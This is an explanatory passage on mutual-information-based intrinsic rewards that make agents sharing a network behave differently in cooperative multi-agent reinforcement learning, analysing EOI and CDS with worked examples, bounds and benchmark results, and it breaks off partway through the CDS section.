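# Information-theoretic rewards for different behaviour in cooperative multi-agent learning, and how they are estimated

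## Shared policies, mutual information and its bounds

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and receive a single reward as a team. Researchers hope to apply this to robot swarms, sensor networks and traffic signals, but run most of their tests on video games. Usually all the agents share one neural network, which speeds up learning but tends to make them act alike, even when the team would do better if they acted differently from one another.

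One remedy, best known from methods of 2021, is an intrinsic reward, which the learning algorithm computes itself and adds to the task's reward. Agents receive it when their actions or paths reveal which team member they are. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Methods cannot compute mutual information exactly except in small tasks, so each uses a substitute. Whether the substitute is too high or too low affects what the agents learn to do.

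### One team, many partial views

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of the problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, which no agent sees in full. Each of the n agents receives its own observation and chooses an action. Together the actions move the world to a new state and produce one reward that all the agents share. Because a single observation may leave out something important, an agent does better to act on its history τ, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. The history over a whole episode is called a trajectory. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action a after each history τ.

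Amato notes that, in the worst case, the effort needed to find the best set of policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Practical methods make this easier by training agents centrally and executing their policies separately. During training, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions, but afterwards each agent acts using only its own history.

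Many of these methods use action values, or Q-values. Agent i has a function Q_i(τ_i, a_i) that scores each available action, and it normally takes the action with the highest score. Training also needs a team value, Q_tot, because the reward belongs to the team. If every agent picks its own best action, the result should be the joint action that Q_tot ranks highest. This requirement is called the individual-global-max principle. The simplest way to meet it is to add up the individual values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Q_tot therefore never falls when an individual value rises, so the agents' individual best actions still maximise the team value. The mixing network uses the full state and is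 needed only during training.

QMIX cannot represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, widened the class. They split each Q_i into the value of the agent's best action, V_i, and an advantage A_i = Q_i − V_i, which is zero for the best action and otherwise negative. After a step that brings in team-wide information, QPLEX computes

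Q_tot = Σ V_i + Σ λ_i A_i, with every λ_i > 0.

The weights λ_i may depend on the whole joint action. Because they are positive, they cannot make a negative advantage positive, so the team's best joint action does not change. Wang and colleagues prove that this form covers every value function that satisfies the principle. In any of these methods, an intrinsic reward can be added to the team reward without changing the mixing.

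### What sharing weights gains and costs

Parameter sharing means that one set of network weights computes the values or action probabilities of every agent. With n matching agents, each step of play yields n training examples for the same network. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) points out that this in effect multiplies the training batch by n. After the next update, all agents can use what one agent discovers. On one StarCraft battle map with ten allied units, *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a median win rate of 92.3% for a shared policy and 13.0% for separate ones.

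Sharing a policy also has a drawback. Two agents with the same weights and the same history get the same action probabilities, and agents with similar histories usually get similar ones. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two agents with two actions, where the team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. A shared policy that takes the first action with probability α earns 2α(1−α) on average, which is never more than 0.5. Two separate policies can always choose opposite actions and earn 1. The loss grows with the number of agents. If four agents must choose four different actions, a shared policy does best by choosing uniformly at random, and it succeeds on 24 of the 256 joint actions, or 9.4% of the time.

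Value mixing also handles the two-agent game poorly, but for a different reason. The game has two equally good joint actions, and the agents' individual maxima cannot include both without also including the two bad ones, even if the agents have separate weights.

A simple way to let agents that share a network behave differently is to give the network each agent's index as an extra input, usually as a vector of zeros with a 1 in the agent's position. Rashid and colleagues do this when agents share weights in QMIX. In principle the index is enough, because a large enough network can compute an entirely different policy for each one. It often works in practice too. On a StarCraft map that sets five marines against six, Fu and colleagues' shared policy won 35.3% of games without the index and 89.1% with it.

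Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, found a setting where it works badly. They built two games of ten steps in which agents see everyone's previous actions. One game rewards distinct actions and the other identical ones. The average rewards, over ten training runs, were:

| Agents | Distinct: separate networks | Distinct: shared | Distinct: shared + index | Identical: separate networks | Identical: shared | Identical: shared + index |
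|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With sixteen agents, adding the index raises the shared network's reward only from 0.06 to 0.13 when actions should differ, and cuts it by almost half when they should match. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflict between gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. When two agents see much the same thing but need different actions, the update that helps one undoes the update that helped the other. As a check, they removed the observations and left only the index. The network then did better in the game where actions should differ, and the conflict between gradients almost vanished.

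So the index lets agents behave differently, but it doesn't make different behaviour easy to learn. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) found that a fully shared network beat separate ones on a food-gathering task and on randomised StarCraft battles, where agents mostly do well by picking the same target. Separate networks did better on simulated robots in which different agents control different limbs. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) aim to keep the shared network, since agents need not differ all the time, and to reward agents for differing where it helps. Such a reward requires a measure of how well behaviour identifies the agent.

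### Information about identity

Let id be the index of an agent picked at random from the team, so that each of the n values has probability 1/n, and let x be something that this agent does or sees. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, collects the standard definitions. The entropy of x measures how uncertain it is:

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; a fair coin has an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats. The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

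KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and the order matters, since p supplies the weights in the average. Mutual information is then

I(x;id) = E[log p(x|id)/p(x)] = H(x) − H(x|id) = H(id) − H(id|x).

Here E is the average over agents and what they do, and H(x|id) is the entropy of x once the agent is known. The numerator p(x|id) is one agent's distribution, and the denominator p(x) is the team's distribution, which is the average of its agents' distributions. Mutual information is therefore also the average KL divergence of each agent's distribution from the team's.

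Suppose two agents can each go left or right, and agent 1 goes left with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. Over the team, left and right are equally likely, so H(x) = 0.693. Each agent's own entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325. The mutual information between action and identity is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This is an average, and the log ratio of an agent's probability to the team's can be far from it for a single action. The ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 when agent 1 goes left and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 when it goes right. A reward built on this ratio therefore penalises an agent heavily for taking its less likely action.

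Agents act repeatedly, and an action tells less about identity if the history has already told most of it. Conditional mutual information takes this into account:

I(a;id|τ) = E[log p(a|τ,id)/p(a|τ)].

The numerator is the conditional policy, a given agent's action distribution after history τ. The denominator is the marginal policy, the action distribution an observer would expect after τ without knowing which agent produced it. It is the average of the agents' policies, each weighted by p(id|τ), the probability that the agent produced τ. These weights all equal 1/n only when τ gives no information about which agent produced it.

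If the two agents act twice, with the same probabilities each time, and the first action was left, then the probability that the agent is agent 1 is now 0.9. The probability that it goes left again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the second action has entropy 0.471 nats. Its entropy when the agent is known is 0.325 nats, so it adds only 0.471 − 0.325 = 0.146 nats of information about which agent is acting. By the chain rule, the two actions together carry the sum of their contributions, 0.514 nats. Li and colleagues use the same rule to divide the information in a trajectory between actions and observations.

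The sum has a ceiling. Since H(id|x) cannot be negative,

I(x;id) ≤ H(id) = log n.

The ceiling, ln n, is 0.693 nats for two agents, 1.39 for four and 2.30 for ten. A variable reaches it when it identifies the agent with certainty, and nothing observed afterwards can add more information. The ceiling applies to trajectories of any length and to continuous observations, because identity is still one of n possibilities. In a 100-step episode with four agents, the true information therefore averages at most 0.014 nats a step. If agents start in different places and can see where they are, the first observation may reach the ceiling before any agent has acted.

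### When a learned distribution stands in for the true one

The only known distributions in these formulas are the uniform one over identities and, in some algorithms, the policy. Methods replace the others with learned distributions, and whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low depends on which term they replace.

Put a learned q(x|id) in the numerator and leave everything else exact. Multiplying and dividing by the true p(x|id) gives

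E[log q(x|id)/p(x)] = I(x;id) − E[KL(p(x|id)‖q(x|id))].

The KL term cannot be negative, so the result is a lower bound. If q in the one-step example gives agent 1 a 70% probability of going left instead of 90%, and agent 2 a 30% probability, the estimate drops from 0.368 to 0.252 nats. The difference of 0.116 nats is the KL divergence between the agents' actual behaviour and q. Fitting q to that behaviour by maximum likelihood closes the gap.

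Now keep the numerator exact and put a learned r(x) in the denominator. The same manipulation gives

E[log p(x|id)/r(x)] = I(x;id) + KL(p(x)‖r(x)).

The estimate is now an upper bound. In the two-step example, ignoring the first action and setting the denominator for the second to 0.5 gives 0.368 nats for the second step instead of the correct 0.146. The two steps then add up to 0.736 nats, above the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for two agents. The overestimate of 0.222 in the second step is the KL divergence between the true marginal (0.82 and 0.18) and the assumed one (0.5 and 0.5).

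Overestimating a quantity that agents are trying to maximise is usually more troublesome than underestimating it. An agent can raise a lower bound by revealing more about its identity or by behaving in a way that q describes better. It can raise an upper bound by revealing more about its identity or by taking actions to which r assigns low probability, and these need not have anything to do with identity. For example, if two identical agents both go left nine times in ten, their actions carry no information about which agent is which. But if the denominator still assigns equal probability to left and right, they earn 0.368 nats, the same as the pair that had specialised. The reward is then a bonus for novelty, which may help the team explore but does not make its members different.

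If a method replaces both distributions, the two errors have opposite signs, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The same holds for conditional mutual information, with every term also conditioned on τ. These results assume that the average is taken over the behaviour being measured. QMIX and QPLEX learn from a memory of past episodes, so averages over that memory reflect a mixture of older policies, not only the current one. Estimating the averages from finite samples adds further error.

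A rearrangement avoids the awkward denominator. By Bayes' rule p(x|id)/p(x) equals p(id|x)/p(id), and p(id) is known to be 1/n. The only unknown left is p(id|x), the probability that agent id was the source of x, and a classifier q(id|x) can learn to estimate it:

I(x;id) = E[log q(id|x)] + log n + E[KL(p(id|x)‖q(id|x))].

Dropping the last term, which cannot be negative, leaves a lower bound,

I(x;id) ≥ E[log q(id|x)] + log n.

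A classifier that always assigns probability 1/n to each agent scores zero, and a perfect one scores log n when behaviour always reveals the agent's identity. Overconfidence lowers the score. In the one-step example, agent 1 has probability 0.9 after a move to the left, and agent 2 has probability 0.9 after a move to the right. A classifier that assigns these probabilities recovers the full 0.368 nats, while one that assigns 0.99 instead of 0.9 gets 0.224. Belikov derives the same bound for single agents that learn a repertoire of skills, with the skill's label in place of identity, and remarks that sorting observations among a few labels is much easier than modelling the distribution of the observations. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, state the bound for robots that should find several ways to do one task.

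This simplicity depends on p(id) being known. When the reward conditions on a history, p(id|τ) replaces 1/n and must also be estimated. Because it is in the denominator, errors in the estimate push the value up again.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from two games. One is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) leaves out the game's economy and keeps the control of individual units in combat. Each allied unit is an agent with a limited field of view, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. An agent can move, stop or attack a chosen enemy. In the settings listed in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), the team's reward is the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. There are 14 scenarios. In some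 the armies are equal, and in others the enemy has more units. Some also require a particular tactic, such as "corridor", where six units have to block a narrow passage so that twenty-four attackers cannot surround them.

SMAC's battles vary little from one episode to the next. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that on many maps, a policy given only the time step as input wins a fair share of games. The paper's new version of the benchmark generates scenarios at random, so agents have to respond to what they see. A method can therefore do well on the original maps by learning a fixed division of labour that would help little on the randomised ones.

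Google Research Football, by Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), is a three-dimensional football simulator with realistic physics. It includes full matches and the Football Academy, a set of shorter exercises such as a counter-attack or three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Most multi-agent studies use between one and five of these exercises, according to *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023). In Li and colleagues' version, each attacker chooses among 19 actions, including passing, shooting and running in eight directions, and the team receives no positive reward until it scores. To succeed, players must do different things at the same time, but agents that share a network often all run for the ball. Each player sees its own position, so when starting positions are fixed, an observer could probably tell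 the players apart from the first frame.

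## EOI: rewarding agents for being recognisable from what they observe

Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one of the simplest rewards of this kind. Their method, EOI, trains a classifier to predict which agent received a given observation. At every step agent i receives

r + α p(i|o_i),

where r is the team reward, o_i is the agent's current observation, p(i|o_i) is the probability that the classifier assigns to agent i, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The classifier sees neither the agent's action nor its history. Acting differently therefore earns an agent more only if it leads to different observations.

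### How small differences grow

Jiang and Lu motivate the method with two agents and two items, one of which is much easier to reach. Either agent can earn the team a point by collecting the easy item, so both learn to go there and then rarely explore far enough to find the other item. The team would do best if each agent went to a different item.

Suppose there are two items, one easy and one hard, and an observation shows only which one an agent has gone to. Agent 1 goes to the easy item 90% of the time and agent 2 80% of the time. An accurate classifier gives agent 2 a probability of 0.8/(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.47 at the easy item and 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.67 at the hard one, so agent 2 gets a larger bonus at the hard item even though it usually goes to the easy one. If agent 2 starts going to both equally often, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.83 once the classifier is accurate again. The gap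 between them, which is agent 2's incentive to choose the hard item, has more than doubled. Agent 1's incentive to stay with the easy item grows by the same amount.

The loop can start only if the agents already behave differently. If both agents go to the easy item 90% of the time, an accurate classifier assigns each agent a probability of 0.5 at either item, and neither agent has a reason to change.

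To train the classifier, the algorithm stores each observation with the index of the agent that received it. It then minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(i|o_i), on random batches of these pairs. Bonuses go out of date as the classifier changes, so the algorithm recalculates them before each update.

### A probability in place of its logarithm

EOI's classifier can serve as the q in the classifier bound, E[log q(id|o)] + log n. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trace this type of bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). They note that it often cannot be evaluated, because it includes the entropy of the variable being predicted, which is usually unknown. For agent identity that entropy is log n, so the lower bound can be computed from EOI's classifier. However, EOI's reward uses the probability q rather than its logarithm.

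The reward therefore stays between 0 and 1. If the classifier is accurate, the average reward is 1/n when observations carry no information about identity and 1 when they always identify the agent. This average tends to rise with mutual information but isn't a lower bound on it. The probability and its logarithm differ most as rewards when the classifier is badly wrong. If the classifier assigns the correct agent a probability of 0.01, the agent receives 0.01 from EOI but would receive −4.6 from the logarithm. A bounded reward is easier to balance against the task's reward, but it hardly penalises confident mistakes.

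A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic and quadratic rules as examples. The plain probability is not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 60%, but 0.6 from claiming certainty. EOI trains its classifier with the logarithm, so the reward does not itself cause overconfidence, but overconfidence from another source can still raise the agents' average reward.

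Other methods with similar classifiers keep the logarithm. In *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train a single agent to perform a range of skills without any task reward. They draw a skill z at the start of each episode and give the agent a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), which is higher in states s from which the classifier q can identify the skill. They derive this reward as part of a lower bound and add a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the skills more distinct. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that EOI resembles DIAYN, with agents in place of skills, but argue that such a reward is too weak on its own for a team.

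*AIR* (Zhou, Zhang and Fan, 2024) likewise derives the bound for agent identity. Its classifier takes an agent's trajectory and action as input, and AIR adds a multiple of log q to the action's value when the agent chooses an action. A positive multiple makes agents favour actions that identify them, while a negative one makes them favour actions that mislead the classifier, which tend to be actions they seldom take. AIR adjusts the multiple during training, so it does not always encourage agents to behave differently from one another.

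### Making the classifier more confident

Early in training the agents behave much alike, so the bonus gives each one little guidance on where to go. Jiang and Lu add two terms to the classifier's loss to strengthen the bonus.

One term, called positive distance, penalises differences between the classifier's prediction for an agent's current observation and its prediction for one of that agent's last four observations. The idea comes from face recognition, where a network learns to place pictures of the same person close together. If an agent is recognisable at one point on its path, this term makes it more recognisable over the next few steps.

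The other term is called "mutual information". It is derived from I(o;id) = H(id) − H(id|o). Every agent contributes the same number of observations, so H(id) is fixed, and raising mutual information means lowering H(id|o). Jiang and Lu calculate this entropy from the classifier's own predictions and train the classifier to reduce it.

That substitution changes what the term does. The true H(id|o) depends on how the agents behave. Training the classifier on stored observations can make it more confident, but it does not change the agents' behaviour, so the true H(id|o) stays the same.

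Suppose, for example, that two agents receive two equally common observations. The first observation comes from agent 1 in 60% of cases, and the second comes from agent 2 in 60% of cases. The true mutual information is 0.020 nats. An accurate classifier assigns probability 0.6 to the more likely agent and 0.4 to the other, while a sharpened classifier assigns 0.9 and 0.1.

| Classifier | Average reward | Classifier bound (nats) | Information implied by the classifier's own entropy (nats) |
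|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Sharpened: 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.291 | 0.368 |

Sharpening the classifier raises the agents' reward even though their behaviour has not changed. The classifier bound falls below zero, where it is still valid but useless. The regulariser is designed to raise log n minus the classifier's entropy, which overstates the information by a factor of 18. A quadratic score falls from 0.52 to 0.34, so it would have revealed the mistake.

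Jiang and Lu's defence is that the classifier both estimates who saw what and serves as an inductive bias, meaning that it steers learning towards certain solutions before the data support them. The example shows how this could work. With the accurate classifier, agent 1 earns 0.6 at one observation and 0.4 at the other, a difference of 0.2. With the sharpened classifier, the difference is 0.8, so agent 1 has four times the incentive to seek out the observation already associated with it. If both agents follow their incentives, they separate, and the classifier's exaggerated predictions become correct.

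The example also exaggerates how much the method's settings would sharpen the classifier's predictions. Jiang and Lu give the entropy term a weight of 0.1 in their grid worlds. A flexible classifier trained to the minimum of cross-entropy plus this term would assign about 0.61 to the likelier agent, not 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take a weight of about 1.5. If two agents behaved identically, the classifier at the minimum would still assign 0.5 to each for any weight below 1. This seems to conflict with Jiang and Lu's remark that the term can make agents more distinguishable even when their initial policies are the same. But a real classifier trains on limited data and never quite reaches the minimum, so the term may work by amplifying chance differences early in training.

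### Adding the reward to MAAC and QMIX

Jiang and Lu combined EOI with two existing algorithms. One is MAAC, an actor-critic method in which each agent has a policy (the actor) and a separate network (the critic) that estimates how much reward will follow. Because every agent has its own critic, the algorithm can give agent i's critic the reward r + α p(i|o_i).

QMIX is harder to adapt because it learns from a single team reward. Adding everyone's bonuses to that reward would hide which agent received which bonus. EOI instead gives each agent a second network, the intrinsic value function, which predicts the agent's future bonuses. This network takes as input the agent's observation and the values that the agent's Q-network assigns to its available actions. Its training target is the current bonus plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

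Each agent's Q-network then receives two updates at once. One reduces the error in the team value Q_tot, as in ordinary QMIX. The other, weighted by α, changes the action values in the direction that increases the bonuses predicted by the intrinsic value function. This is possible because QMIX does not require an individual action value to equal any particular amount of reward. The mixing network is unchanged.

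In either version the agent receives a bonus at every step, so it can be rewarded repeatedly for revealing the same thing. With MAAC in the grid worlds, α is 0.2. Over a 30-step episode with four agents, ignoring discounting, an agent that the classifier always recognises receives a total bonus of 30 × 0.2 = 6, while one that it cannot distinguish from the others receives 30 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 1.5.

The bonus is also never negative, so longer episodes bring more of it. In a StarCraft battle, this gives agents a slight reason to delay winning. DIAYN keeps the −log p(z) term in its reward partly because it makes the reward non-negative whenever the classifier does better than chance, which similarly encourages the agent to stay alive. The paper adds that the term can be dropped in tasks where the agent should finish quickly.

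Jiang and Lu also use the classifier to help agents learn from one another's experience. Agents with shared weights do this automatically, but agents with separate networks do not. EOI partly makes up for this by randomly reassigning a fifth of each training batch among the agents and weighting each reassigned experience by p(i|o), the probability that its new owner would have made that observation. In their tests, this sped up learning considerably, while leaving out the weights led to lower rewards. The weights were large at first and became very small once the agents had specialised. The correction is exact only if the classifier is accurate, so the terms that make the classifier overconfident also distort the correction.

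### When identity shows without any change in behaviour

The classifier can use anything in the observation, whether or not the agent's choices produced it. Suppose two agents start in opposite corners, never leave their own halves of the map and can see their own coordinates. The classifier soon identifies both with near certainty, so each receives almost the full bonus whatever it does. The bonus then has almost no effect on which action is best and gives the agents almost no reason to divide the work. The same happens if the observation includes the agent's index.

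This is a practical concern in StarCraft. According to *SMACv2*, the original benchmark fixes starting positions and unit types, so an agent's position on the map or its unit type may reveal which agent it is. *SMACv2* randomises both in every episode, so position and unit type are much less useful for recognising an agent.

Even where agents' behaviour does cause the difference, the difference may be trivial. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that two skills can be distinguishable because they visit slightly different states, without differing in any meaningful way. For example, the classifier could distinguish two football players who both chase the ball, a metre apart. One remedy they describe is to give the classifier only selected features of the state. For a simulated four-legged robot, they chose the position of its centre of mass, so skills had to differ in where the robot went. But the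 designer has to know in advance which differences matter.

The problem remains when actions are added to the classifier's input. Zhou and colleagues write the probability that agent k produced a trajectory as the product of its action probabilities, divided by the sum of the same products for all agents. This is correct only if every agent is equally likely to receive the trajectory's observations. When agents start in different places, their observations also help identify them, and a classifier trained on real trajectories will use that information.

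### Pac-Men and Windy Maze

Jiang and Lu designed three small grid worlds in which agents start close together, so that they have to become recognisable mainly by where they go. In all three, each agent sees the five-by-five square of cells around it, and the team receives its reward only at the last step.

In Pac-Men, four agents start at the centre of a maze with four rooms, and dots appear at random positions in the rooms. Agents can move or eat a dot, and the team's reward is the number of dots eaten in 30 steps. Over five training runs, plain MAAC and QMIX earned the lowest average rewards. A map of the QMIX agents' positions showed three of the four going to the same room, where they competed for dots. Dots in the bottom room are easy to find early in training, and once agents had learned to go there, they seldom explored the other rooms.

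EOI without its two regularisers did somewhat better. Adding either one led agents to spread out and eat more dots. With both, the four agents each went to a different room and earned the highest reward. The bonus rose before the team's reward did, which fits the claim that the classifier guides the agents towards specialising. This early rise doesn't show that the "mutual information" term measures information, since a more confident classifier can also raise the bonus directly.

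The four QMIX agents had separate networks with different random initial weights, so their action preferences differed widely from the start. When Jiang and Lu instead gave all four networks the same initial weights, EOI without the regularisers did much worse, while the full version did almost as well as before. The regularisers therefore matter most when agents start out alike.

Windy Maze is a T-shaped corridor with a treasure box at each end of the crossbar. Two agents start at the bottom and have 15 steps, too few for one agent to open both boxes. In part of the maze, wind blows an agent to the right 40% of the time, whatever the agent does, so even random movement often leads to the right-hand box. Agents trained with MAAC or QMIX opened one box on average over ten runs. EOI without regularisers barely helped, because the wind and the small maze made the two agents' paths similar. With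 the regularisers, both agents first learned to open the right-hand box, and then one of them switched to the left for a larger bonus.

The left-hand box also tests exploration, so Jiang and Lu compared EOI with EDTI, which rewards agents for visiting unfamiliar states and for influencing one another's expected rewards. EDTI's results fluctuated because agents with similar policies tended to explore the same places. When both left to explore, the team's reward fell, which drew them back to the right-hand box. EOI can break this symmetry because one agent can earn a bonus for going where the other does not. It attracts agents to observations already associated with them rather than to new ones.

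Jiang and Lu also tested EOI when agents have no need to differ, using a version of Pac-Men with dots only in the bottom room. EOI with QMIX reached the same average reward as QMIX alone. In this task, at least, the bonus was too small to draw agents away from the dots.

### Firefighters and a StarCraft battle

The Firefighters task requires agents to do different kinds of work. Four agents start in the same burning area of a forest. A second area is also on fire, and two others contain rivers. The agents share a tank holding four units of water. Putting out one burning cell uses one unit, and pumping at a river adds one. The reward is the number of cells put out in 20 steps.

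MAAC and QMIX earned a reward of about 4, because their agents used the water in the tank on nearby fires and never refilled it. With EOI added to MAAC, two agents pumped water while the other two fought fires in different areas. MAAC with EOI had the best result over five runs. EDTI also earned more than 4, but less than EOI.

ROMA, a method built on QMIX, infers a role for each agent from its observations and generates part of the agent's network to suit that role. It learned much more slowly than EOI with QMIX and reached a lower reward. Jiang and Lu suggest this is because ROMA has many more parameters to generate and gives similar roles to agents that start with the same observation.

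Jiang and Lu compared EOI with DIAYN indirectly, by testing a two-level method in which each agent first learns a set of skills with DIAYN and then learns which skill to use. The skills were diverse, but they might leave out something the team needed, such as pumping water. In another version, agents learned the skills and the choice between them at the same time, and settled on putting out nearby fires before other skills had developed. EOI trains with the team's reward throughout, so useful differences can earn more than useless ones. The tests probably favoured EOI, because Jiang and Lu ran ROMA, EDTI and both skill-based methods with their default settings, in an environment designed to require a division of labour.

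Jiang and Lu also ran EOI on "8m", a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight marines. Over three runs it learned faster than QMIX and ROMA. But they found that the best strategies here don't require agents to have different observations or trajectories. They attribute the faster learning to extra exploration, since their settings reduced random actions from 100% to 5% within the first 10,000 steps. The result is evidence that the bonus can help exploration in a larger environment, but not that it produced a useful division of labour there.

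Jiang and Lu gave each agent its own network in both the grid worlds and the StarCraft battle, because parameter sharing leads agents to behave alike. Where agents started with identical weights, those weights could still diverge during training. The experiments therefore show that a recognition bonus can stop separate networks from converging on the same behaviour, but they do not test whether it can do so when all agents share one network.

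## CDS: rewarding trajectories that reveal the agent

CDS (Li and colleagues, 2021) is for agents that share a network. Its reward depends on the whole trajectory, including the actions, unlike EOI's bonus. CDS also gives each agent a few weights of its own and penalises their use. Li and colleagues describe the aim as "being diverse when necessary".

### Splitting the information in a trajectory

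CDS aims to raise I(τ_T;id), the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ_T over an episode of T steps. A trajectory starts with an observation o_0. At each step the agent takes an action, whose probability depends on the history so far, and then receives an observation, whose probability depends on the history and the action. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole trajectory:

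p(τ_T) = p(o_0) Π p(a_t|τ_t) p(o_{t+1}|τ_t,a_t).

Conditioning every factor on id as well gives p(τ_T|id). The logarithm of the ratio between the two is a sum, so

I(τ_T;id) = E[log p(o_0|id)/p(o_0)] + Σ E[log p(a_t|τ_t,id)/p(a_t|τ_t)] + Σ E[log p(o_{t+1}|τ_t,a_t,id)/p(o_{t+1}|τ_t,a_t)].

Li and colleagues leave out the first term, the information in the starting observation, because the environment determines it. They call the sum over actions "action-aware diversity", I(a;id|τ), and the sum over observations "observation-aware diversity", I(o′;id|τ,a), where o′ is the next observation.

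The next observation can identify an agent even when its history and action do not. Suppose two agents start at opposite ends of a map, see only the cells around them, and both ends look alike. A step forward brings one agent to a river and the other to a fire, while a step back brings either of them to a blank wall. If both step forward, their actions reveal nothing, but the next observation identifies the agent and provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information. If both step back, neither the action nor the observation distinguishes them. An agent can therefore raise observation-aware diversity by choosing actions that lead it to see surroundings or teammates that identify it.

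Because each term conditions on the history, the exact objective rewards an agent only for new information. Once the river is part of the agent's history, seeing it again brings no further reward. EOI, by contrast, rewards an agent at every step for being recognisable.

If the first observation already identifies every agent, as it probably does in the football exercises, the other two parts are zero whatever the agents do. Because the objective leaves out the starting observation, an exact version would then add no reward. CDS still gives a bonus there because it has to approximate several of these distributions, including the marginal policy p(a|τ).

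### The reward and its three weights

CDS agents are ε-greedy: they take the action with the highest Q-value except for a small fraction ε of the time, when they choose at random. Their action probabilities therefore depend on which action has the highest Q-value, but not on how much higher it is. Suppose two agents choose between the same two actions and ε is 0.05, the value Li and colleagues use after the first 500,000 steps. The action carries 0.576 nats of information about the agent's identity if the agents prefer opposite actions, however slightly, and none if they prefer the same action, even if one agent is almost indifferent.

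Li and colleagues therefore replace these probabilities with a softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β1 Q). A larger β1 makes the distribution sharper. If the two agents prefer opposite actions by a margin of 1 in Q-value, the information is 0.030 nats with β1 = 0.5 and 0.328 nats with β1 = 2. The measure changes gradually as the agents' Q-values diverge, but it depends on the scale of those values and hence on the scale of the task's rewards.

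For observations, CDS trains a network q to predict an agent's next observation from its history, action and identity. The full intrinsic reward at step t is

r^I = E_id[β2 KL(softmax(β1 Q(·|τ_t,id)) ‖ p(·|τ_t)) + β1 log q(o_{t+1}|τ_t,a_t,id) − log p(o_{t+1}|τ_t,a_t)].

E_id denotes the average over the agents. CDS multiplies r^I by a further weight, β, adds the result to the team's reward, and trains the team value Q_tot on the sum, using QPLEX to combine the individual values. EOI keeps the agents' bonuses separate, but CDS adds them together because all the agents affect how distinctive any one of them looks.

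The KL term compares an agent's softmax policy with the marginal policy, averaging over all the agent's possible actions. Averaging avoids the large penalties that a log ratio gives for unlikely actions. But the term depends only on the history, so when used as an ordinary reward, it is the same whichever action the agent chooses at that step. An agent can increase it only by reaching later situations in which team members prefer different actions.

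The weight β2 sets the importance of the action term relative to the observation term. The role of β1 is less obvious, because it appears twice. Besides sharpening the softmax, it multiplies log q but not log p. If both distributions were exact, the observation part would average

H(o′|τ,a) − β1 H(o′|τ,a,id) = I(o′;id|τ,a) + (1 − β1) H(o′|τ,a,id).

This equals the mutual information only when β1 is 1. Below 1, the reward includes a bonus for observations that remain unpredictable when the agent's identity is known, which becomes a penalty above 1. Suppose the next observation is one of four equally likely symbols, independent of identity. Its mutual information with identity is zero, but the agents receive a reward of 0.693 with β1 = 0.5 and -1.386 with β1 = 2. At β1 = 0, the identity-conditioned prediction drops out, leaving a reward for rare observations.

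When observations are continuous, the values of log q and log p depend on the units of measurement. The units cancel when β1 is 1. Otherwise, the choice of units adds a constant to the reward at every step, which can favour longer or shorter episodes.

Li and colleagues choose β1 from 0.5, 1 and 2, and say this choice adjusts the balance between H(τ) and H(τ|id). Every setting they report uses 0.5 or 2, so the reward would not measure mutual information in any of their experiments, even with perfect estimates of every distribution.

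### Shared values with individual exceptions

A bonus for differing is of little use if the network can hardly represent different behaviour. CDS therefore splits each agent's action value in two:

Q_i(a|τ) = Q^S(a|τ) + Q_i^I(a|τ).

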